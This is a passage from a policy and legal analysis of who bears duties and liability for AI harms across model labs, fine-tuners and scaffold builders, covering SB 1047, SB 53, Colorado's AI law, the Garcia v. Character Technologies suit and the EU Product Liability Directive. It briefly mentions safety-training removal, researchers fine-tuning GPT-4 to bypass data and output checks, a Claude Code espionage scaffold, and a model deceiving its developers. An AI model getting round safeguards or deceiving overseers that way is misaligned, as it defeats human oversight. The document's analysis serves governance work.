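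The main thresholds, $100 million and 10^26 operations, imply a price of $30 million for 3 × 10^25 operations. At that price, a modifier who met the compute test would also have met the $10 million cost test, so the cost test would have mattered only once the price of compute fell to a third of that level.

An earlier draft, described in the newsletter post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set the line at a quarter of the original model's compute instead of a fixed number, much like the EU's one-third rule. That draft also required the first developer to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed the line, which the EU's rules do not. A fixed number is simpler because the modifier needs to know only its own compute.

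In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes at length, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that SB 1047 did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. None of the quoted objections concerns the derivative rule, and the committee's analysis of SB 53 does not explain why that rule disappeared.

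The most likely reason is that the duties changed. A law that forbids dangerous releases must specify who counts as releasing a modified model. SB 53 mostly requires a company to describe how it manages risk and then follow that description, so its sponsors could leave the question open. After the veto, Newsom also convened an expert working group, which recommended transparency. During the final negotiations, SB 53's sponsors gave up independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

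The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations asked for SB 53 to exempt frontier developers from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. This would have been the reverse of SB 1047's rule, protecting the original developer without giving the modifier any duties. The enacted statute does not include the exemption.

### A fine-tuner with 10^24 FLOP

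Suppose a laboratory with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $200 million to train a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights. Another firm downloads them and fine-tunes the model for chemistry research using 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $1 million at the same price per FLOP.

Under SB 53, the chemistry version is a frontier model because its total training compute is 2.01 × 10^26 operations. The firm is not a frontier developer because it has used only 1% of the required compute. The laboratory is a large frontier developer, and it published its report when it released the original weights. Nobody has to publish a report on the chemistry version. If that version later helped someone make a nerve agent that killed 60 people, the laboratory would have to report the incident if it concerned one of "its frontier models". The Act doesn't settle whether a copy that someone else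 has altered still counts as one of them.

The RAISE Act will give the same answer from January 2027, provided the model has some connection with New York.

Under SB 1047, the fine-tune is at one-thirtieth of the compute threshold and one-tenth of the cost threshold. The chemistry version would have been a derivative, and the laboratory would have been responsible for it. The firm avoids the developer's duties in all three cases, but only SB 1047 would clearly have made someone responsible for the altered model.

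A scaffold builder trains nothing, so it can't be a frontier developer in either state, however capable its product is. Under SB 1047, the laboratory would have stayed responsible for the model inside the scaffold. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said application developers would have little or no new duty.

SB 53 gives the laboratory some reason to think about scaffolds. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for combination with other software, and a large developer's framework must address foreseeable catastrophic risks from deployment. But harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the model didn't materially contribute to it. After a scaffold-driven attack, the laboratory and the scaffold builder might argue over who contributed what, and the experiments with swapped models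 and scaffolds suggest this would be hard to settle.

The table adds two larger fine-tuners working from the same base model at the same price.

| Party | SB 53 and RAISE | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer | Developer, also responsible for derivatives |
| Fine-tuner, 10^24 FLOP | No duties | No developer duties; laboratory responsible |
| Fine-tuner, 4 × 10^25 FLOP | No duties | Developer of a new covered model |
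| Fine-tuner, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Frontier developer | Developer of a new covered model |
| Scaffold builder, no training | No duties | No developer duties; laboratory responsible |

The third row shows most clearly what was lost by dropping the old rule. A firm could spend $40 million retraining a frontier model, change it substantially and owe no report to anyone. Cursor easily passed the EU's one-third threshold for becoming a provider, but on a rough estimate it added only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to make Composer 2, about a tenth of what either state requires.

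Under these definitions, a frontier model can also have no frontier developer. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. Neither company has used more than 10^26 FLOP itself, so neither has any duties under these laws.

### Colorado's test of what the change does

Colorado took a different approach in 2024. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, defined a developer as anyone doing business in the state who develops an AI system or "intentionally and substantially modifies" one. A substantial modification was a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment by an AI system. The Act's main duties concerned "high-risk" systems, which made or substantially influenced consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire them.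 The Act called a business that used such a system a deployer.

This definition did not depend on compute. A firm that retrained a CV-ranking tool on its own past hires might use a trillionth of the compute behind a frontier model and still become a developer, because those hires can reflect prejudice. Since the definition applied to systems rather than weights, a scaffold builder could also qualify. The chemistry firm would have had no high-risk duties, however dangerous its model, because the model made no decisions about individuals.

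Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it, and on 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. LawFuel reports that this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a judge suspended enforcement, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

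The new law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision. It removes the duty of developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination (Ropes & Gray, 2026). It restructures its definitions of both and exempts developers that use the technology only for research or internally (Byte Back, 2026). Developers must still give documentation to the businesses that use their tools (DLA Piper, 2026). The attorney general must write rules on what "materially influence" means by the day the law takes effect.

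Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that Colorado's 2024 Act made parties jointly liable, while the new law divides liability by fault and limits a developer's share to uses it intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. The maker of a general chat assistant never offered for hiring therefore has a good defence if an HR manager uses it to rank applicants. This approach resembles the FDA's claims rule and has the same weakness.

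Colorado requires deployers to tell people who receive an adverse decision how to find out the system's name, version and developer, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. A rejected applicant might learn that a small firm built the tool, but probably not whose base model it runs on.

### Why the frontier laws stay narrow

California's and New York's approach has two advantages. Very few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, so a state office can read every report. These companies can also pay for risk assessments, and many already publish them. Anthropic made both points in its letter supporting SB 53, adding that the law would stop laboratories from cutting back their safety disclosures to compete. As one of those laboratories, Anthropic also had an interest in rules that it already followed and its competitors might not.

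A laboratory that hosts its own model also controls the weights. It can retrain the model, watch for misuse or cut off a customer, and its corrections reach every product that uses the current version. California's working group thought openness about a base model's risks would also help other firms in the supply chain adjust their safety practices.

The argument from control fails once a laboratory publishes its weights, and the strongest open models now come mostly from China. Their makers can fall outside these laws by training efficiently enough to stay under the compute threshold. Pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, took only about a thirtieth of that threshold. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a laboratory with no assets in the United States. An American firm that builds on such a model doesn't take on the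 laboratory's duties, so the chain may have no regulated developer.

The working group had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that small entities can build influential and potentially risky models. The industry groups quoted that warning and complained that SB 53 ignored companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That was an overstatement, because smaller frontier developers must still produce the short report and the incident reports. But those duties are weak without a penalty.

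Like the EU's one-third rule, these laws do not cover someone who removes a model's safety training with little compute. SB 1047 would have required the original laboratory to anticipate such changes, which would have burdened laboratories that publish weights and might have persuaded some not to publish them. California and New York avoided that burden, but their laws impose no duty on the person who removes the safeguards.

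California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both considerations favour keeping a compute threshold over adopting a test of what a modified model can do.

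The department could at least address cases where a frontier model has no frontier developer, by recommending that the definition of a frontier developer include whichever company's training takes the model's total training compute past 10^26 operations. This might cover a small firm that happened to train last, but if its revenue were less than $500 million, it would not have to publish a full safety framework.

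## Character.AI and Google: suing the maker of a component

The AI Act, device law and the American frontier laws impose duties before anything goes wrong, so they have to identify a responsible company in advance. Liability law applies after someone is hurt, and it can hold several companies responsible at once. A patient harmed by the clinic's triage assistant could sue the software company, the data firm and the laboratory together. The claim against the laboratory would usually be the hardest, because the laboratory supplied only part of someone else's product. A Florida mother made this kind of claim against Google, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed it to proceed.

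### The component-part rule

Florida courts take their rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The supplier of a component is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

1. The component was itself defective, and its defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

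Suppose a company sells valves to a boiler maker. If a valve cracks at a pressure it should withstand, the company is liable under the first rule. If the valve is sound but the company's engineers helped fit it where heat would destroy it, the company is liable under the second. If the company only sold sound valves from a catalogue, it is not liable for the boiler maker's bad design.

The first rule is hard to apply to a base model because a base model has no single purpose. A model that invents a drug dose once in 200 answers may be a good component for a story generator but a bad one for a pharmacy app. The second rule depends on how closely the laboratory worked with its customer.

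### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, when he was 14, Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. According to his mother's complaint, he became dependent on it and his mental health declined. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

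Google did not make or distribute the app. The allegations about its role appear in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered whether the case could go ahead and had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Shazeer and De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep developing the technology. They began work on their start-up while still at Google and left that November. In May 2023 Google began to supply the start-up with cloud computing and specialised chips in return for a note convertible into shares. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's model, and it rehired both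 founders.

Google argued that Garcia had not identified any proprietary Google part in the app. The judge agreed that Google would have supplied no component if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had described publicly. But Garcia also alleged that the model was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. She identified the defect as the model's humanlike manner, which she said led her son to read too much into what the chatbots wrote. The judge found these allegations sufficient for a component-part claim.

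The judge also accepted that Google might have taken a substantial part in the integration, because Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. This reasoning is weaker. The order mentions an earlier case in which designing car seats jointly with the car maker Saturn did not count as substantial participation, and joint design looks closer to integration than renting out chips does. The ruling makes more sense if it rests on the allegation that Google also supplied the model. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* nevertheless warns that cloud and hardware providers may face claims alongside model developers.

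Garcia's separate claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing also survived. This claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models, and the judge noted that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. Few laboratories know as much about any one customer as Google allegedly knew about Character Technologies.

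The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech. The judge was not prepared to call the output speech at that stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. This distinction matters for any product that causes harm by giving bad advice.

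Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports Google's statement that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". No jury decided whether that was right, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Google, Character.AI and both founders, and that the defendants had settled four other cases too. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The earlier order letting the suit proceed shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but other courts don't have to follow it.

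In Garcia, the parties disputed whether Google had supplied the model, but nobody would dispute that an ordinary laboratory supplied its own. The second rule hardly applies to a laboratory that sells the same access to every customer and doesn't help build their products. A laboratory whose engineers help the clinic's software company adapt the model is more exposed. This gives laboratories an unfortunate reason to avoid working closely with the customers who most need their help.

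### A lawsuit that first blamed a different model

A lawsuit over sexual images of children shows how hard it can be to identify the supplier. In March 2026 three teenagers in Tennessee sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that the perpetrator had used an unnamed outside app powered by xAI's Grok (SFist, 2026). They also claimed that xAI had licensed its technology to outside developers, some of them overseas, in a way that distanced it from liability. In July they amended the complaint to name Stability AI, which publishes the weights of its models, as a defendant, alleging that the app relied on its image tools (Michigan Public, 2026).

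The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says that Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain such images and later removed safety restrictions because a safer version was less popular. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations by early December 2026. If they are true, the claim would be easier than most against a model supplier, because the fault was in the model before any app maker used it. The lawsuit relies partly on federal statutes against child exploitation and trafficking, so a ruling might do little to clarify the component-part rule.

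Claimants can also sue a supplier as its customer's agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI tools for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. That theory fits a vendor that does part of the employer's job better than it fits the laboratory that supplies the vendor's model.

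### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes component liability. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. An app launched in 2025 could still come under the new rules, because a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, counts as placing a new product on the market.

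Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their damage. They don't have to prove fault. Software is a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, so a rented model counts too.

The directive makes these companies liable:

| Company | When it is liable | Defence specific to its role |
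|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the finished product | The product is defective, even if the fault lies in a component it bought | None |
| Manufacturer of a component | The component is defective and made the product defective | The defect comes from the product's design, or from the product maker's instructions |
| Company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it | It counts as the manufacturer of the modified product | The defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect |

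When two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from either. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. No contract can limit what a company owes the injured person.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the recitals, free and open-source software is software that anyone may run, copy, change and pass on, and uploading it to an open repository does not normally place it on the market. If a company then builds the software into a commercial product, the company can be liable for the software's defects, but the original developer can't.

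It is uncertain how far this protects laboratories that publish weights. A university that releases a model for research is probably protected. A company that gives weights away to win customers for its paid hosting service may be acting commercially. A laboratory might also lose the exclusion if its licence forbids medical use, because not everyone could then use the software freely, even if it added the ban to protect itself.

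### Whether a new provider is also a new manufacturer

A fine-tuner needs to know whether its training is a "substantial modification". The directive refers this question to product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk.

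Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that the AI Act already contains the threshold. They regard the Act as the specific product safety law for AI, which therefore takes precedence over the EU's general product safety rules, and they think its definition of substantial modification should also apply under the directive. A company that becomes a new provider under the Act would then automatically become a new manufacturer, provided it also supplies the modified product. This would be convenient for a fine-tuner, which would need only one assessment to learn its position under both laws and could use the tests it ran as a provider to help defend itself in court.

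The AI Act's definition is hard to apply here because it measures a change against a high-risk system's first conformity assessment, which a general-purpose model has never had. If the Commission's one-third criterion for models applied instead, a firm that used little compute to strip out a model's safety training would not be a manufacturer by modification, even though it had raised the risk. Hacker and Holweg avoid this result because their test for a new provider also counts risk, but the Commission has not adopted that test. Until it does, courts would do better to apply the directive's fallback to models, since it depends directly on whether the change made the product more dangerous.

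The question may matter less than it seems, because the directive also treats anyone who develops a product, or puts their own name on one, as its manufacturer. A data firm that sells a fine-tuned model under its own brand would find it hard to deny that it is the model's manufacturer.

The original maker also remains liable for defects introduced by a substantial modification if it authorised or consented to the modification, because the modification is then within its control. The laboratory's hosted fine-tuning service fits this rule well, because the laboratory itself ran the nurse-call training. An open licence that expressly allows changes might fit it too. Under the recitals, a maker doesn't consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it, but an express licence to modify goes further than that. If courts read such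 licences as consent, publishing weights commercially would be much riskier.

### Wrong dosing advice in a third firm's app

Suppose a laboratory outside the EU publishes a model's weights for free download. A German data firm trains the model further on pharmacy leaflets and sells the result to a Portuguese company, which puts it in an app that answers questions about medicines. A patient who has missed two doses of her blood thinner asks what to do. The app tells her to take three at once, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

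| Company | EU directive | American component-part rule |
|---|---|---|
| App company | Liable for the whole product, including the model | Not a component maker; liable as the seller if the court sees a design fault |
| Data firm | Liable if its fine-tuned model is defective | Liable if its model was defective, or if it took a substantial part in building it into the app |
| Laboratory | Possibly liable if it published the weights commercially and they already had the defect | Probably not liable, unless the original model was defective in itself |

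The app company would probably argue that it supplied information, because the recitals say that information is not a product and give e-books as an example. That argument should fail, because the app generates an instruction for one patient rather than displaying a leaflet someone else wrote, and the recitals expressly cover AI systems that cause damage when they run. The argument would be stronger in Florida, because the judge in *Garcia* excluded claims based on ideas and expressions. The patient's lawyers there would have to blame the app's design, such as its lack of any check on doses.

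The data firm might argue that the app company told it to train the model to give short, confident answers without warnings, which is a defence if that instruction caused the defect. It could also argue that the error was already in the laboratory's weights, but it would then have to show that its training had not affected the part at fault. A firm that refurbished a machine could show this if it replaced the motor and the fault was in the old door, but if fine-tuning shifted all of a model's weights, there may be no unaffected part.

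Even if the patient wins, she may not collect the full award. Suppose a court awards her €300,000 and the app company has €40,000. She can collect the full €300,000 from the data firm, which can then try to recover up to €40,000 from the app company. If the data firm has failed too and the open-source exclusion protects the laboratory, she is left with €40,000. The directive does not require companies to carry insurance. It allows but does not require member states to compensate such victims through special schemes.

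She also has to find the companies. Her claim against the app company is fairly simple if the company is in Portugal. If it were outside the EU, she could sue the importer or the company's authorised representative instead. A distributor becomes liable if she asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it doesn't do so within a month. The same rule can cover an app store, but only if the way the store presents the app would lead an ordinary customer to think the store or someone under its control was providing the app. The laboratory may have an EU representative because of the AI Act, and the directive's recitals suggest that such representatives can also be liable.

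She may not know that the data firm exists. If she can show her claim is plausible, the court can order the app company to disclose relevant evidence, which would include the name of the model and the records of her conversation. If the company refuses, the court must presume the app was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Such a rule might have helped the Tennessee teenagers, whose lawyers first connected the app to the wrong company's model, or at least to only one of two.

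### Proving which layer caused the harm

Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability between the original provider and the modifier by testing the original and modified models on the same inputs. The modifier is liable if only the modified model gives the harmful answer. The original provider is liable if the original model gives it in a statistically significant number of cases. If both contributed, both are liable.

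This is a sensible experiment, but "statistically significant" is the wrong threshold, because with enough repetitions any model that ever makes the mistake will make it a statistically significant number of times. Suppose experts put the patient's question to each model 1,000 times, and the original recommends the triple dose 8 times and the fine-tuned version 60 times. A court needs to decide what error rate is too high, and that rate differs between a general model and one sold for pharmacy questions. The experts should also test the original inside the app, since the app's instructions may have suppressed or encouraged the error.

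This works only if someone has kept the original model. Downloaded weights are easy to keep, but a laboratory may have retired a hosted version years before the trial. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository of unmodified models, and a law that would presume the original provider liable if it had not deposited its model.

The directive accepts less precise proof when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then has to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause, and the company can try to rebut the resulting presumption. Claimants who rely on ordinary negligence in national courts usually get no such help. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made their task easier, but withdrew it.

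### Where liability reaches further than advance duties

Under the directive, a court judges a product's safety by its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its intended use, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A model provider that knows people ask its chatbot about medicines therefore can't rely on having made no medical claim, although it can under device law. Liability also covers fine-tuners far below the one-third threshold and scaffold builders whose products are not high-risk, with no general exemption for small firms.

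Advance duties and liability also support each other. If the app company skipped required device approval, the patient can use that failure as evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the broken rule was meant to prevent this kind of injury. A company that did the required tests has records it can use in its defense.

Much of the harm AI products do falls outside the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. An applicant whom a recruiting tool rejects because of her age has to rely on discrimination law or other national law. Courts can sometimes adapt that law. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to act on defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them, and Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same reasoning to language models.

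Contracts between the companies can still change who bears the loss. A small software firm can persuade the app company that integrates its component to give up the right to recover money from the firm. The patient can still sue either company, but if the app company pays, it bears the whole loss. The company with the better lawyers may therefore pay less than its share of the fault. A large laboratory can seek a similar result by requiring customers to cover its losses.

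Companies can also settle, as Google and Character.AI did, before a court has decided who was at fault. The directive requires member states to publish final appeal judgments and the Commission to collect them in a public database. Settlements will not appear in it, so a software company trying to find out what laboratories are responsible for may have few judgments to consult for years.

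## Proposals for dividing duties between model providers, fine-tuners and scaffold builders

Most proposals for reform don't wait for the courts. They would give companies duties in advance, but they disagree about which companies.

Williams and colleagues compare the options in the most detail. One is to clarify how negligence law applies to fine-tuners and scaffold builders and publish voluntary guidance, without writing new rules for them. Guidance is cheap and lets a government test a requirement before making it compulsory, but a firm that deliberately removes a model's safeguards will ignore it. Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and require model providers to plan for what others may do to their models. They would add duties for downstream firms only if modified models kept causing enough harm.

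### Duties on the model provider alone

The case for regulating only the model provider is strongest when a product's abilities come mainly from pre-training. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), governments could identify who was preparing a large training run by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict the model's capabilities from the size of the run. The American states with frontier laws have taken this approach. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an advocacy group's blueprint for federal law, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models using unspecified criteria, so federal pressure also falls on model providers.

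This approach misses what others do to a model afterwards. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to get more out of a model without training a better base. The simplest is to let it work for longer. DeepSeek's V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A government might connect a model to classified data on software flaws, which the laboratory didn't have when it tested the model. Others build better scaffolds, which anyone can copy once someone publishes the design. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate scaffold around Claude Code for cyber espionage.

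Defenders of model-only rules can reply that the base model still limits what a scaffold can do. Most of the striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, including Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown security flaw. Goemans and colleagues accept this and want to add to the model provider's duties rather than replace them. They suggest that laboratories estimate what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, and test again after release as new scaffolds appear. The advice is good, although nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies shared the work.

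Better testing by the laboratory would still do little for the clinic, because tests for weapons expertise and hacking ability won't reveal that one customer's triage assistant misreads descriptions of chest pain in a language rare in its training data. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that some risks arise only when a model is combined with particular tools in a particular setting, so someone has to keep managing them after the laboratory has finished its work.

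### Regulating large firms instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company and everything it does with AI. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing or training advanced, general AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

They object to compute thresholds partly because the thresholds miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini was much smaller than o1 yet could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Compute is also hard to count. A law would have to specify whether to include training runs that fail and restart, experiments that improve nothing, and compute used for learning after release, and each state could answer differently. A rule triggered by dangerous behaviour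 would be worse, because a company could avoid regulation by not looking for it.

Some dangers also come from the company rather than any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a training method, or quietly abolish the internal body that checks its safety decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose services can become risky overnight because of a failure inside the bank. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug rarely changes like this after it leaves the factory. A hosted model that its owner updates and monitors every day is more like the bank's service.

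Regulating the whole company suits a laboratory that works on several layers, because the law would reach its base models, fine-tunes, scaffolds and internal systems. If the law also covered affiliates, it would stop a trick that Williams and colleagues describe, in which a laboratory sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent is not allowed to use.

However, it leaves out every small firm. The chemistry company that spent $1 million fine-tuning a published frontier model would have no duties, and neither would the clinic's data firm. Even a rich scaffold builder might be exempt, because the sample trigger is based on spending on developing or training models. Goemans and colleagues add that rules for companies work poorly when model weights are published, may favour established firms if they require a licence, and can become box-ticking.

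Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that they never meant this to be the only kind of AI regulation. They are concerned with new dangers from the most advanced systems, which in the United States come from five to ten companies. This is a good answer for a model that learns to deceive its developers, since that would happen inside one of those companies, but it doesn't help with a stranger who removes the safeguards from weights one of them has published.

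The American government may do something similar. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, which an agency would supervise and whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics mainly argue that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling. Unless the organisation also admitted downstream firms, it would leave the same gap.

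### Direct duties on some downstream firms

If the law covers only the laboratory, a regulator that finds a dangerous fine-tune has to ask the laboratory to deal with it. Duties placed directly on fine-tuners would let the regulator act against them, and well-meaning firms would know what the law requires of them. Even a simple duty to register would show officials who is modifying which models.

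The firms are hard to regulate because they are so numerous and varied. Many couldn't afford much compliance work, and some would leave the market or ignore the law. A firm may also lack the information to notice that it has weakened a safeguard. Rules tied to particular uses can apply more widely than expected. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, under which a small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

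Williams and colleagues would regulate only some downstream firms. They look for selection criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't cover too many firms, but they find problems with every candidate.

| Criterion | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue or number of staff | Picks firms that can afford to comply | Poor guide to risk |
| Control over the weights | Picks firms better able to fix the model | Burdens users of open models and misses fine-tuning through a laboratory's service |
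| Compute or money spent on the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards, and a firm can stop just below the line |
| Kind of change, such as altering safety features | Closer to some real dangers | Ignores how large the change is and may miss new techniques |
| Kind of data, such as data on biological weapons | Targets particular dangers | Misses dangerous changes that involve no fine-tuning |

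They then combine several criteria into three questions:

1. Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the downstream firm owes nothing.
2. Has the firm intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, it has duties.
3. If it hasn't, does it have other reasons to believe that its change could have raised the risk to an unacceptable level? Reasons might include a warning from the laboratory, much better performance on dangerous tasks, or a great deal of added compute.

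A firm with duties would register, describe its changes and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that the firm has dealt with it. It could do so by showing that the modified model still fits the laboratory's safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The EU's one-third rule misses someone who uses little compute to remove a model's safety training, but this scheme would cover them.

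Limiting downstream duties to models the law already covers would miss some important cases. If the law covered only models above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Cursor would have had no duties for Composer 2, because its base model, Kimi K2.5, was probably trained with far less compute. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker model could become dangerous if greatly improved, but they want downstream duties to reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to new models. The best reply is that a firm that adds three times the base model's compute has become a model provider, and the law should treat it as one.

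The word "knowingly" creates a different problem, because a firm that weakens a model's safeguards by accident won't know it unless it runs tests. The clinic's data firm, which only wanted a model that understood nurses, would probably have no duties. Williams and colleagues suggest, as voluntary guidance, that laboratories recommend tests for modified models. Requiring every fine-tuner of a covered model to run a short version of those tests before and after training would close much of the gap at little cost.

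There is a reasonable argument for waiting, because Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm. They note, however, that it is hard to prove the link between a harm and a modification. Officials who wait for proof will need a way to record which incidents involved modified models.

### Making the provider watch and restrict its customers

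Another proposal keeps the duties on the laboratory but also makes it responsible for overseeing its customers. The laboratory might have to vet firms before they can fine-tune its model, refuse very large fine-tunes, watch for training data about chemical weapons and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The EU already requires something similar of companies that sell chemicals suitable for making bombs, which must check that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. Several laboratories say that they already monitor customers and forbid attempts to get round safety features, so a law would partly make existing practice compulsory.

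This works best when the laboratory hosts everything. It runs the nurse-call training on its own machines, so it could test the resulting model before letting the data firm use it. Even then, a determined customer may evade its safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite researchers who used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, bypassing checks on the training data and on the model's inputs and outputs.

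A laboratory that publishes its model's weights has no customers to monitor, but the firms that rent out computing power could do some of the monitoring. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud company inspect a customer's records only if an automated check finds signs of dangerous content and the customer's computing use has also jumped. They warn that privacy law, commercial confidentiality and technical limits may make this impractical.

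A laboratory that plans to publish a model's weights has its best opportunity to act before release, when it can fine-tune the model itself to see what others could make it do and then decide whether to publish. Williams and colleagues also propose "buffers", which would require a laboratory to meet a stricter safety standard if it intended to allow certain modifications.

A laboratory that has to answer for its customers may forbid too much or keep private conversations too long. It may also compete with the customers it supervises, as Anthropic does by selling a coding agent while supplying models to other firms' coding tools. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls the general problem "authority without consequence". The laboratory knows its model best, but it doesn't know a customer's contracts, local law or approval process, and the customer suffers if the laboratory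 blocks a necessary action. Wang, who is affiliated with a company and promotes a particular control method, would let laboratories limit what models can do but leave decisions about individual actions to the organisation using them.

That seems right for most business decisions. A law could require laboratories to restrict customers only for a short list of severe dangers, such as biological weapons, and give customers that are cut off a quick way to challenge the decision.

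### How a weak rule can lower safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study how companies respond when a rule covers only some of them. The generalist in their game is a model provider, and the specialist is a firm that adapts the model for a particular use. The game goes in this order:

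1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The generalist brings the technology to some level of safety, or stays out.
4. The specialist raises the level further, or stays out. If either stays out, both get nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is one number, and a safer product earns more. Write S₀ for the level when the generalist has finished and S₁ for the final level. The payoffs are:

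generalist = δ × r × S₁ − c₀ × S₀²

specialist = (1 − δ) × r × S₁ − c₁ × (S₁ − S₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the generalist's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Because of the squares, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

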